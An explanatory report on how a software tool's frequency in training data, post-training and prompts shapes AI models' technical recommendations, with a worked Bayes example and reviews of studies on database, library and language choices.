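# How the Popularity of Software Tools in Training Data Shapes AI Technical Advice

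## What it means for popularity to drive technical advice

Software developers increasingly ask AI models which tools to build with, including libraries (reusable code that a program calls), frameworks (reusable code that sets the structure of a whole program), databases, and cloud services. These models learn from text and code in which some tools appear far more often than others. A model may therefore recommend a tool partly because the tool is common in its training data, whether or not it suits the job.

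AI technical advice now reaches most professional programming. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on a worldwide survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90% were using coding agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026. Coding agents are AI systems that can edit files, install packages and run code in a project, as well as make suggestions. JetBrains sells such agents, but it weighted the survey answers to resemble the world's developers.

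Suppose a developer types only "I need a database, what should I use?" The reply will probably name a product and give reasons for it. Whether the product is a good choice depends on facts the developer left out.

SQLite is a database engine that runs inside an application and keeps its data in a single file. Its developers publish a checklist of those facts for choosing between SQLite and a client/server engine such as PostgreSQL or MySQL, which runs as a separate program and answers requests from many others. The checklist points to client/server if a network separates the data from the application, if many processes must write at the same instant and cannot take turns, or if the data may grow into the terabytes. In every other case it points to SQLite. The developers have an interest in recommending their own product, but the questions are sensible. They concern fit, which is how well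 a tool meets the stated requirements of a task, regardless of its popularity.

The bare request states no requirements, so a careful adviser would ask about them. A model that answers immediately must rely on a default, which can come from several sources.

### From the request to the answer

Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text. If PostgreSQL often follows questions about databases in the training text, the model becomes more likely to produce it after similar questions. Companies disclose little about what that text contains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, other datasets and synthetic data from other models. In a public summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) lists technical documents among the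 web material and gives March 2024 to July 2026 as the period of collection. A tool that appeared in June 2026 had only a few weeks to be written about before collection ended, while the crawl could reach decades of older pages about an established tool.

Post-training covers the later stages of training that shape how the model answers. People or other models may rate its replies, and automatic tests may run its code and reward what works. Either can unintentionally shift the model's preferences. Raters may favour a product they recognise, and a test machine may have only certain packages installed. After post-training, a model can therefore recommend PostgreSQL more or less often than it would have from the pretraining text alone.

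The rest happens when the developer asks a question and the model draws on its context, which is everything it processes as it answers. The context usually starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions written by the company running the product, which can name tools. In a guide to prompting its 2025 model GPT-5, OpenAI suggested Next.js, React and Tailwind CSS, among others, for new web applications, according to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*. A company that copies those names into its system prompt passes OpenAI's suggestion on to all its users, most of whom will never read the prompt.

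Project files matter as well. If the developer asks from inside a project that already lists a MySQL driver as a dependency, "use MySQL" is a reasonable reply, and it reflects the preference of whoever set up the project.

Some systems also search the web before they reply. They might find *What are the top database platforms in 2026?* (2026) by Redgate, a seller of database software. It shortlists PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQL Server, Oracle, MongoDB, Snowflake and Databricks for new projects, but not SQLite. A model that relies on this page will tend to leave out SQLite too, even if the name appeared often in its training data.

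The last influence is chance. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and most products then draw from them at random, so the same request can produce PostgreSQL one time and SQLite the next. A single reply is very weak evidence of a preference. Researchers need to repeat the request many times and calculate a pick rate, which is the share of usable answers in a category in which a tool is the main choice. When they write that a model "favours" or "prefers" a tool, they mean that its answers tend to choose that tool, without implying anything about what the model wants.

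### Why the influence is hard to see

Suppose the model recommends PostgreSQL for its reliability, its ability to handle growth and its large community. These points would be fair even if the model had chosen PostgreSQL only because the name is common in its training text, and the reply could read exactly the same. The developer cannot see how often each tool appeared in that text, and usually cannot see the system prompt either. Asking the model to explain its choice does not reveal whether this happened, because training adjusts numerical weights and does not store a count of mentions that the model could look up.

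In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow (2026), which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, 93% of respondents called source attribution at least somewhat important for trusting AI output. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16% visit the site more often to look up the source of an AI answer. Both figures may be too high for developers at large, because Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own channels (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Attribution works when a recommendation rests on a page the model has just retrieved, but the model has no page to cite for a tendency it learned from millions of documents.

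Testing the output offers limited protection against a poor choice of tool. In the same Stack Overflow survey, 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. A developer can verify within minutes that a database starts and the code runs, but may need a year of growing traffic to find out whether a different database would have served better. By then, moving the data is expensive.

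A coding agent may choose a database without anyone discussing which one to use. When someone asks for an application that tracks customers' orders, the agent can install a database package as part of the work, and the choice becomes one line among several hundred new ones. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes agents as mostly monitored at work, but a reviewer looking for bugs has no particular reason to question a database that works.

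### Popularity, training frequency, documentation, quality and fit

Strictly speaking, a tool's popularity is how widely people use it, which researchers estimate from downloads, market share, surveys, or stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its training frequency is how often it appears in the text and code a model was trained on. The two are related, but people may have little reason to write about a tool even if it is used almost everywhere.

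SQLite comes close to being that tool. SQLite's *Most Widely Deployed and Used Database Engine* estimates that more than four billion smartphones each hold hundreds of SQLite files, for a total of over a trillion databases in use, and that this is probably more than all other database engines combined. The estimate is rough and comes from SQLite's own developers, but even a tenth of it would be more than a hundred billion databases.

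DB-Engines, by contrast, is a popularity ranking run by Redgate. Its score combines search-engine results, search interest, questions on technical forums, job advertisements, LinkedIn profiles and posts on X. According to DB-Engines, the score does not measure installations or use. Few people write forum posts about a database like SQLite when it is built into their phone's address book. HelloGitHub's *July 2026 Database Ranking* (2026) reproduces the DB-Engines table for that month, in which SQLite comes eleventh with 94 points and Oracle comes first with 1,132.

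A measure of how much people talk about a database is probably a better proxy for its frequency in training data than a count of installations, but it is still imperfect. The score counts job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles, which may hardly appear in a model's training data, and leaves out source code, where SQLite may be far more common.

Documentation consists of the manuals, tutorials and answered questions about a tool. It makes the tool appear more often in the training data and, unlike passing mentions, gives the model worked examples of how to use it. A developer who expects an AI system to write most of the code might reasonably choose a well-documented database for that reason alone.

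Quality is how good a tool is in general, meaning how reliable, fast and well maintained it is. Surveys measure it indirectly. In Stack Overflow's *Databases* (2026), about 12,000 respondents marked the databases they had used in the past year and those they wanted to use in the next. The share of a database's users who want to keep using it is a fair but rough sign of its quality.

| Database | Popularity score (HelloGitHub's copy of the DB-Engines table) | Respondents who want to use it (Stack Overflow) | Users who want to keep using it (Stack Overflow) |
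|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1,132 | 4.1% | 31.5% |
| MySQL | 846 | 15.3% | 38.2% |
| PostgreSQL | 687 | 43.9% | 62.3% |
| Redis | 153 | 20.5% | 51.0% |
| SQLite | 94 | 28.8% | 56.4% |
| Valkey | outside the top 20 | 5.7% | 56.2% |

Of the six tools in the table, Oracle has by far the most written about it and the least satisfied users. Valkey, which developers split off from Redis in 2024, has users about as loyal as SQLite's, but few other people want to use it. The table omits fit because fit depends on the task as well as the tool. For example, PostgreSQL is an excellent database but a poor choice for a thermostat.

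Despite exceptions like these, the five properties usually rise together. A good tool attracts users, who publish code, ask questions and write tutorials, all of which may end up in training data. They also report bugs, which leads to fixes that improve the tool. Employers then look for people who know it, so more people learn it. Popularity can even become part of fit, if the stated requirements include being able to hire staff who already know the tool.

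This makes it hard to learn anything from a model's recommendation of PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL is widely discussed, and it leads the survey both in the share of people who want to use it and in the share of its users who want to keep using it. A model that recommends it could be repeating the most frequent name, passing on the considered opinion of experienced developers, or matching a sensible general-purpose tool to a vague request.

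### Three claims and what would test them

Discussions of the subject often treat three claims as one:

- Models favour popular tools.
- They do so even when another tool fits better.
- Training frequency is the cause.

Each claim can be true without the ones below it. A model might favour popular tools and rarely give bad advice, because popular tools are often a good fit. Or it might recommend PostgreSQL for projects that have no use for it, mostly because of something in post-training rather than how often PostgreSQL appears in the training data.

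To test whether models favour popular tools, researchers can send them many requests that name no product and compare how often they pick each tool with some measure of its popularity. Pick rates that rise with popularity would support the claim. Choosing the baseline for comparison is harder. In the Stack Overflow survey, 44% of respondents wanted to work with PostgreSQL, so a model that named it in 44% of its answers would roughly match developers' preferences, while one that named it in 95% would turn a common preference into a near-universal one. Some people would say both models favour PostgreSQL, and others would say only the second does, so a reported pick rate is hard to interpret without a clear baseline.

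Researchers can test whether models pass over a better fit by using tasks with a known answer. For example, SQLite is the right choice, by its makers' checklist, for a recipe collection used by one person on one laptop with a few megabytes of data. If models keep recommending PostgreSQL for it, that supports the claim. The researchers should then change the requirements so that forty clerks write to the same data at once over a network, and see whether the recommendation changes. A model that answers PostgreSQL both times is right about the second task only by luck. If it recommends SQLite for the first task and PostgreSQL for the second, that is evidence against the claim. Because experts disagree about fit, the judges need to settle the right answers before they see what the models chose. They also need to include some tasks where the popular tool is correct, since otherwise a model that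 always named something obscure would get full marks.

The causal claim needs the most evidence. Popularity, documentation and quality tend to rise with training frequency, so a correlation between frequency and pick rate cannot show which of them is responsible. The cleanest test would be to train two models on the same material except for the number of times one tool appears, ideally an invented tool with no reputation, and then compare their recommendations. A pick rate that rises with the number of appearances would show that frequency is at least one cause, while an unchanged rate would count against the claim. Training large models twice is expensive, so researchers may settle for partial tests, such as comparing a model before and after post-training, or removing the system prompt and search results to see whether the preference remains. A preference that appears only after post-training,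 or only with a particular system prompt, must depend substantially on something other than raw frequency.

Outsiders also cannot count the mentions of a tool in a proprietary training mix, so they have to use downloads, GitHub stars or a score like that of DB-Engines. These measures can disagree widely, as SQLite's eleventh place in the DB-Engines ranking shows. Even an exact count would not be enough. A database that people praise on a thousand pages has the same training frequency as one they complain about on a thousand pages. If models recommend only the first, their advice depends on what people wrote as well as how often they wrote it.

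## How frequency in training data becomes a preference

A model that learned to predict its training text perfectly would name each tool in a given situation as often as the text does. That alone can make a common tool look like the model's favourite. Bayes' rule, the formula for combining prior odds with new evidence, shows how large the effect can be.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer sends a request r, and the model will answer with either database A or database B. The odds of A over B are:

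P(A | r) / P(B | r) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(r | A) / P(r | B)]

P(A | r) is the probability of A given the request. The first bracket is the prior odds, meaning how often A appears as an answer to database questions in general, relative to B. The second bracket is how typical this request is of questions people answer with A, relative to questions they answer with B.

Say the training text contains 20,000 database questions with the answer A and 1,000 with the answer B. A developer mentions an unusual requirement that appears in 2% of the A questions and 10% of the B questions. The requirement is five times as common among B questions, but A questions are 20 times as frequent overall, so it appears in 400 A questions and 100 B questions. The model therefore names A 80% of the time.

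Temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, can then widen the gap. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 16 to 1, so the model names A 94% of the time. A system that always picks the most likely answer names A every time.

The table shows how often the model names A as the request points more strongly to B.

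| Factor by which the request points to B | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no stated requirements) | 95% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 25 | 44% | 39% | 0% |

In the last row, a developer adds a second, independent requirement that also favours B by a factor of 5. B overtakes A, and a low temperature now helps B because it amplifies the lead of whichever tool is ahead.

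Temperature settings in this range are common. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer of OLMo 3 7B recommends 0.6, which would turn odds of 4 to 1 into about 10 to 1. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), models with default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7 used a narrower range of libraries than models with a default of 1.0. However, the first group was open and the second closed, so they differed in more than temperature.

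### What the example leaves out

Recommending A 80% of the time does the developer no harm if both databases would do the job. If only B would, the model gives the wrong answer four times out of five, even though it reproduces its training text faithfully. The factor of 5 measures how people write about the two databases, which may have little to do with which one fits the developer's needs.

The formula describes an ideal text predictor choosing between two answers. A real model only approximates that predictor, and it chooses among many tools. It also writes names in pieces called tokens, and temperature acts on each token separately. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which can lead them to consider a requirement they would otherwise neglect.

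The prior also depends on how often a tool appears in text like the answer the model is about to write, rather than on its total mentions. A tool can therefore be common in the training data but uncommon in recommendations. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) had Tulu 3 8B continue sentences after pretraining but before it was trained to answer questions. It continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 attempts, and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20.

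Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) derive a more pessimistic version of the formula in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They assume that once a prompt offers two candidates, its other details do not change the odds between them, so the model favours the more frequent association. In their example, a person wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models answer "walk" because text usually links short distances with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

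On 500 everyday questions of this type, DeepSeek's model was wrong 36.4% of the time, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. The models used the decisive detail in most cases, so the assumption is too strong as a general description. A second test, with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, is more troubling because models often picked the wrong scientist even though they answered separate questions about the deciding facts correctly. Both tests show that a strong association can override a stated requirement, but neither establishes that training frequency made the association strong, because the training data of most of these models is secret.

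Hu and colleagues allow for an exception when two candidates often appear together in the training text, because a model can then learn which details should decide between them. Many texts compare SQLite and PostgreSQL, including the checklist that SQLite's developers publish. Few compare a new database with its alternatives, so its odds of being recommended may depend more on how often it appears in the training text.

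### Changing the frequencies on purpose

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tested the causal effect of frequency directly by training small models on text in which entities appeared at different frequencies. The models had 163 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and were asked questions such as which of two countries is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but France appears about three times as often in the training text, so a model that relies on frequency will answer France.

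Early in training, the models did rely on frequency, which predicted their answers most strongly at around step 200. This effect had faded by step 1,000. The models then tended to choose whichever country came first, or whichever came last. They learned to compare actual areas only if the training data included enough worked comparisons. A 0.1% share was enough, but 0.01% was not.

The researchers then selected different text so that countries appeared about equally often. The early reliance on frequency became much weaker, and it almost disappeared when they evened out the worked comparisons too. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the effect, at least in small models, but selecting text with more mentions of Madagascar and fewer of the United States also changes what the text is about.

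For larger models, the evidence is only correlational. Chan and colleagues examined copies of OLMo 2 32B saved at different points in its pretraining. Frequency best predicted the earliest copy's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the comparison tasks. In eight of those versions, the correct answer was the smaller item, so the more frequent name was usually wrong. Later copies used other strategies, and the model eventually used the real values to compare country areas.

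A large model can thus stop relying on frequency when it can learn the comparison well from its training text. The small models, however, were still more accurate late in training when the right answer was also the more frequent one. Reliance on frequency may be harder to overcome when choosing between a famous library and an obscure one than when comparing countries, because few people have written comparisons of the two libraries and there may be no agreed answer.

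### Frequency and what a model can recall

Frequency also affects the second bracket of the formula. A model can match an unusual requirement to B only if it has learned that B meets it, and it has fewer chances to learn this if B is rare in the training data. If the model has only partly learned the connection, so that the request favors B by a factor of 2 instead of 5, the odds of A are 10 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

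By 2022, researchers had found that models did better on tasks whose terms were common in the training text, as Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) recount in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They counted the training documents that contained both halves of each fact, such as France and Paris, and found that the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. But the model also recalled some facts that were rare in Catalan or Spanish, mainly because it had learned them from English.

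Merullo and colleagues studied how language models represent facts internally. A model represents the name "Miles Davis" as a long list of numbers. For some kinds of fact, a single fixed calculation converts the numbers for any musician into the numbers for the instrument that musician plays. In OLMo-7B, this structure formed consistently once the two halves of a fact, such as the musician and the instrument, had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, another open model, and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

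The structure's effectiveness correlated more strongly with joint appearances (0.82) than with appearances of the first name alone (0.66). If the same pattern holds for tools as for musicians, a few thousand pages that connect a database with a particular job may help it more than a much larger number of passing mentions. Merullo and colleagues could also use a model's internal structure to estimate how often a term had appeared in its training text. This might eventually let outsiders estimate how often tools appeared in the training data of models whose weights are public but whose data is not.

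When a model recalls a tool poorly, the code it writes for that tool is more likely to fail. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) tested models on the commands programs use to access cloud services. When the required command was rare, IBM's Granite-Code-20B wrote a valid call only 32% of the time. Across the models, most failures came from inventing commands or misusing real ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, but developers who want AI-written code to work the first time may still have a good reason to choose common tools. Post-training that rewards working code could favour common tools for the same reason.

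### Asking models which names are popular

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) directly compared models' answers with counts of mentions in their training text. The researchers used OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B because the training text of both is public. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens and counted mentions of people, places, organisations, works of art and products.

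The researchers drew 5,000 names of each type at random from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned of each, 2,000 names in total. They also counted mentions of each name's aliases, after another model had removed ambiguous ones such as "us" for the United States. Counting mentions of software tools presents the same difficulty, because names like Go, React and Express are also ordinary words.

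The researchers had the models score each name's popularity from 0 to 1,000. They also had the models choose the more popular of two names, taking the majority answer from three attempts, and converted these choices into a ranking. They then calculated rank correlations with the number of mentions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They also calculated correlations with Wikipedia page views, an outside measure of popularity.

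| Measure compared with mentions in the training text | All names, average of five types | All products | 200 least mentioned products | 200 most mentioned products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.269 | 0.343 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.580 | 0.373 | 0.286 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.645 | 0.541 | 0.393 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.708 | 0.470 | 0.416 |
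| 32B model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.434 |

The larger model's paired judgments follow the counts a little more closely than page views do, at 0.795 against 0.755. These figures do not quite support Mozafari and colleagues' conclusion that the judgments align more with training exposure than with Wikipedia popularity. No figure compares the judgments directly with page views, so the judgments might follow page views just as closely as they follow the counts. For the 7B model, page views tracked the counts slightly better than the paired judgments did.

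For rare names, the 32B model's paired judgments matched how often the text mentions each name better than page views did. Among the least mentioned names of all types, the average correlation with the mention counts was 0.308 for the model's judgments and 0.101 for page views. For rare products, it was 0.481 for the judgments and 0.269 for page views. Most software libraries are obscure by this standard, so the model's judgments may also reflect their mention counts better than page views do.

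The overall correlations are high partly because the sample contains only the very famous and the very obscure, which even a rough judgment can tell apart. Within either group, the correlations are much lower.

Judging that something is popular is also different from recommending it. Mozafari and colleagues asked which name was more popular, so a good answer should reflect popularity. A database consultant could correctly rank every product by popularity and still recommend the least popular one to a client.

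### When the popular answer is wrong

Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model favors a popular answer over the correct one. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) prepared several versions of each of 12,210 factual questions, changing only the wrong answers. The baseline version used random wrong answers. In the "popular trap", all three wrong answers had more Wikipedia page views than the correct one, and in a reversed version all three had fewer. The researchers tested 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

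The most striking figure is a correlation of −0.89 between giving a correct answer and choosing a popular option, for DeepSeek-V2-Lite in the trap. The design almost guarantees a result like this because the correct answer is always the least popular option. Even a model that guesses at random chooses something more popular whenever it makes a mistake.

Accuracy is a fairer test, and it barely changed for several small models. On one of the four sets of questions, Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% at baseline, 45.5% in the trap and 44.9% in the reversed version. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 29.3% at baseline to 33.6% in the trap. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong options can be easier to rule out, because they may have little to do with the question.

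There are still signs that popularity biases models' choices. DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most popular options in 66% of the trap questions. It answered 69% of the trap questions wrong, so it would have chosen those two options in only about 46% if its errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong options. Stronger models also lost accuracy on the trap questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% at baseline to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

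Across the 22 models, about 29% of the mistakes in the trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reversed version, so lack of knowledge does not explain all of the errors. Popularity cannot account for the whole 29% either, because some answers would change with any new set of options.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias. They treated each probability from the model as the product of a popularity prior and a belief unaffected by popularity, much like the two factors in Bayes' rule, then estimated the prior and divided it out. Accuracy rose by an average of 27.6 points in the trap for the eight models they highlight, and by 2.2 points in the reversed version. The larger gain is weaker evidence for the method, because pushing a model towards obscure options always helps when the most obscure option is correct. The small gain in the reversed version is more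 reassuring, since a crude push towards obscure options would lower accuracy there.

Developers could not easily use this correction when choosing tools, because it needs the probability of each option, which many commercial services do not provide, and a set of questions with known answers to calibrate it. Telling the models that popular options might be wrong, or asking them to think step by step, was simpler but raised accuracy in the trap by at most 4 points.

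### How post-training changes the odds

So far the example has used odds from pretraining alone. Post-training can multiply them. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the ideal result of training on people's preferences between pairs of answers:

new odds = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

The number β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. At typical values, ideal training multiplies the model's original odds by the raters' preference odds raised to the 10th or even the 100th power. Suppose the original odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A, but 55% of raters prefer the answer that names B, or odds of 11 to 9. The 10th power of 11/9 is about 7.4, so the model now names B about 65% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer A instead, the model names A about 97% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but a slight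 preference among raters can matter more than a large difference in training frequency.

Some evidence suggests that this lean favours what is already common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research in which human raters tended to prefer answers to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Companies also use reward models, which score answers in place of human raters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten of them. For a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common English words. The pattern held in only two of the ten after the researchers accounted for positive words being common. For a prompt about the "worst" thing, it held in eight.

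Vo and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B at different stages of training with 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", making each request 30 times. The share of requests that got the same answer more than 65% of the time rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% at the end of post-training.

Most of this growth came from favourites that disappeared when the researchers put the same question in a different everyday setting. Favourites that stayed the same across settings grew only from 9.8% to 12.6% of requests, and they matched the pretrained model's favourite more often than the others did. Pretraining therefore seems to supply most of the stable favourites, while post-training makes the model settle on one answer to a particular wording. If a model picks a tool at a high rate on a single prompt, the reason may be the prompt more than the tool.

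For brands, post-training can move recommendations away from the name models give most often. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and then asked for a recommendation and a final pick. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 categories. Several of these were software categories, where models picked Firefox over Chrome, Signal over WhatsApp, and Asana over Trello. The market leader usually appeared in the models' lists of recommendations, but they tended to pick something else from the list.

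Parikh traced the change in three open models, including the two that Mozafari and colleagues studied. Training on preferences between answers raised the probability of choosing the eventual pick over the better-known brand by 11 to 24 points. OLMo 3 could hardly have learned this directly from its preference data, because the preferred answers in 260,000 pairs recommended the eventual picks only three times. Parikh suspects that the models judging the answers passed on their own brand preferences. In Tulu 3, where GPT-4o judged the answers, the picks moved 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. The timing is less certain for OLMo 3 7B, whose sampled answers changed only in a later stage of training.

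The OLMo models' judgments of a brand's popularity follow how often it appears in their training data, but the models often recommend a less famous brand. The requests were short and gave no requirements, so it is unclear whether the less famous brand was a better fit.

### The missing study of software libraries

A limited search of research preprints found no study that tests whether a library's frequency in an open training corpus predicts how often models recommend it, with suitability for the task held constant. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) uses real programming questions but measures libraries' popularity, not their frequency in training data. In *BiasBusters* (2025), further training a model on text about one software service made it choose that service more often, but this explained only part of the model's bias.

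Outside software, *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) did hold fit constant. It offered three models one real skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical product details, and the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. This shows that a name alone can determine a recommendation, but the comparison is extreme. The invented brands had no reputation and no mentions in training data, and a careful shopper might also avoid a skin cream that nobody has heard of. A more useful test would compare two established libraries, one mentioned twenty times as often as the other.

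*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) compared six models' recommendations of real brands with several measures of popularity. Google search interest predicted the recommendations best, yet the models often left out large, established brands when the prompt gave only a product category. Some of those brands appeared once the prompt described what the buyer needed. This fits the Bayes calculation, in which stated needs can outweigh a low prior. However, search interest is only a proxy for training frequency.

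The missing study looks feasible. Researchers could count library names in OLMo's public training text, ask experts to write tasks that two libraries would handle equally well, and test whether the model chooses the more frequent one. They should run the test before and after post-training, because Parikh's results suggest that the model's choice could change between the two.

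## Which libraries and languages models use when asked for code

Researchers know more about which tools models choose than about why they choose them. The most detailed measurements are in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, which Lukas Twist and six colleagues first posted in March 2025 and published in July 2026. They tested eight models: GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku from Anthropic, and the open models Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM. These versions date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are for an earlier generation of models. They sent no system prompt, kept the default settings and opened a new session for every request.

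### Libraries in small tasks

The first test used BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that each come with a reference solution. Twist and colleagues kept 525 tasks whose descriptions did not name any external library used in the reference solution. (External libraries are those that do not come with Python.) Each model answered each task three times. The prompt required at least one external library but did not suggest which.

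Each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries across all 525 tasks. The benchmark's reference solutions use only 34, so the low number may come mostly from the tasks. Twist and colleagues see it as a lack of diversity, because more than 7,000 Python libraries have over 100,000 downloads. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* counted 87 distinct dependencies in six models' answers to Stack Overflow questions, only 47 of them third-party libraries.

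All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data, and Matplotlib for charts. Pandas appeared in 58% of tasks. Polars, a newer library with similar functions, appeared in none, although its GitHub stars were growing twice as fast.

The 58% figure seems to include every task for which any of the eight models used pandas in at least one answer. Individually, the models used pandas in 40% to 49% of tasks, and the reference solutions use it in 44%. The complete absence of Polars is harder to dismiss, although the test does not show that Polars would have been better for any of the tasks.

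NumPy is a stronger case. The table below gives three percentages for each model, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix. For comparison, the reference solutions use NumPy in 42% of tasks.

| Model | Share of all 525 tasks in which it used NumPy | Share of those uses where the reference solution has no NumPy | Share of the 305 tasks without NumPy in the reference where it used NumPy |
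|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71% | 44% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 45% | 35% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 39% | 37% | 25% |

The paper's headline figure, that NumPy use departs from the reference in "up to 45%" of cases, is the highest number in the third column. It is a percentage of the tasks in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used NumPy. The paper also reports that models used NumPy in 192 (63%) of the 305 tasks whose reference solution lacks it. That figure combines all the models, since no single model did so in more than 165 tasks.

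Five of the eight models used NumPy far more often than the reference solutions did, and the other three used it about as often. The counting method exaggerates the difference somewhat, because each model had three chances to use NumPy in each task and the reference solution had one.

The requirement to use an external library could also have inflated the numbers. One task asks for a program that fills lists with random integers and calculates the average of each. Plain Python can do this, but a model that has to import something might choose NumPy. To test this, Twist and colleagues varied the prompts for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder. When they made the external library optional or left the instruction out, the same few libraries dominated at similar rates. Usage fell clearly only when the prompt told the models to use Python's standard library unless an external one was strictly necessary.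 At least for these two models, then, the requirement does not explain which libraries they favour.

### Libraries in new projects

The choice of library matters more at the start of a project, when later code will build on it. Twist and colleagues asked models to write the initial Python code for a database project, a neural network, a distributed computing project, a web scraper and a web server. Each model answered each request 100 times.

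The models used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of database responses, and both Beautiful Soup and Requests in every web scraper. For the web server, they used Flask, a framework released in 2010, in 88% of the 800 responses, and FastAPI, released in 2018, in 9%.

The models differed more than those averages show. Five used Flask every time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its responses and Flask in 39%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used FastAPI in 23%. The two Claude models also had the most recent training data in the sample, running to July 2024, which may have favored FastAPI because it was gaining users quickly. However, both models come from the same company, which could also explain the result, and Mistral-7B, with training data to May 2024, never used FastAPI.

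For distributed computing, which spreads work over several machines, the models used Dask in 52% of responses, Ray in 16% and Celery in 0.4%. Most of Ray's share came from Qwen-2.5-Coder, which used it every time. Twist and colleagues present this as another case of models overlooking tools with more momentum, measured by growth in GitHub stars. But Celery, which dates from 2009, is six years older than Dask and has more stars as well as faster growth. If stars measure popularity, the models used Dask far more often than an older and more popular tool, so the claim that models favour popular tools depends on how popularity is measured.

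### Python by default

The next tests left the programming language open. Twist and colleagues took just under 1,100 tasks from six collections and removed any that mentioned a language. Python appeared in 90% to 97% of tasks, depending on the model. The main exception was 129 tasks taken from comments in Java code. Both Claude models used Java more often than Python on these, so they could pick up some hints about the unnamed language.

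Python is a reasonable choice for a short exercise. To make it a worse one, the researchers described five projects where speed or close control of the machine matters:

- a web server for many simultaneous requests
- an application with a graphical interface that runs on different operating systems
- a trading platform with very short delays
- a library for processing tasks in parallel
- a command-line program for system-level work

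Compiled languages such as C++ and Rust usually suit this work better because they run faster and give more control over memory. Yet the models never used Rust in their responses, and the paper reports that Python "remains the dominant choice in 58% of cases".

The 58% is a share of model-project pairs, not of responses. Eight models and five projects make 40 pairs, and Python was the most common language in 23 of them. JavaScript was the most common in eight. A pair counts the same whether Python appeared in all 100 responses or in 53, as it did when Mistral-7B wrote the trading platform.

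Repeating the test can also change which language a model uses most. In the main experiment, Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote the parallel processing library in C++ all 100 times. When the researchers later ran the same request at four temperatures, it used Python in 56% to 69% of responses. Temperature does not explain the switch, since Python led at all four settings. One possible reason is an unannounced change to the service that hosts the model, which the paper mentions as a general risk.

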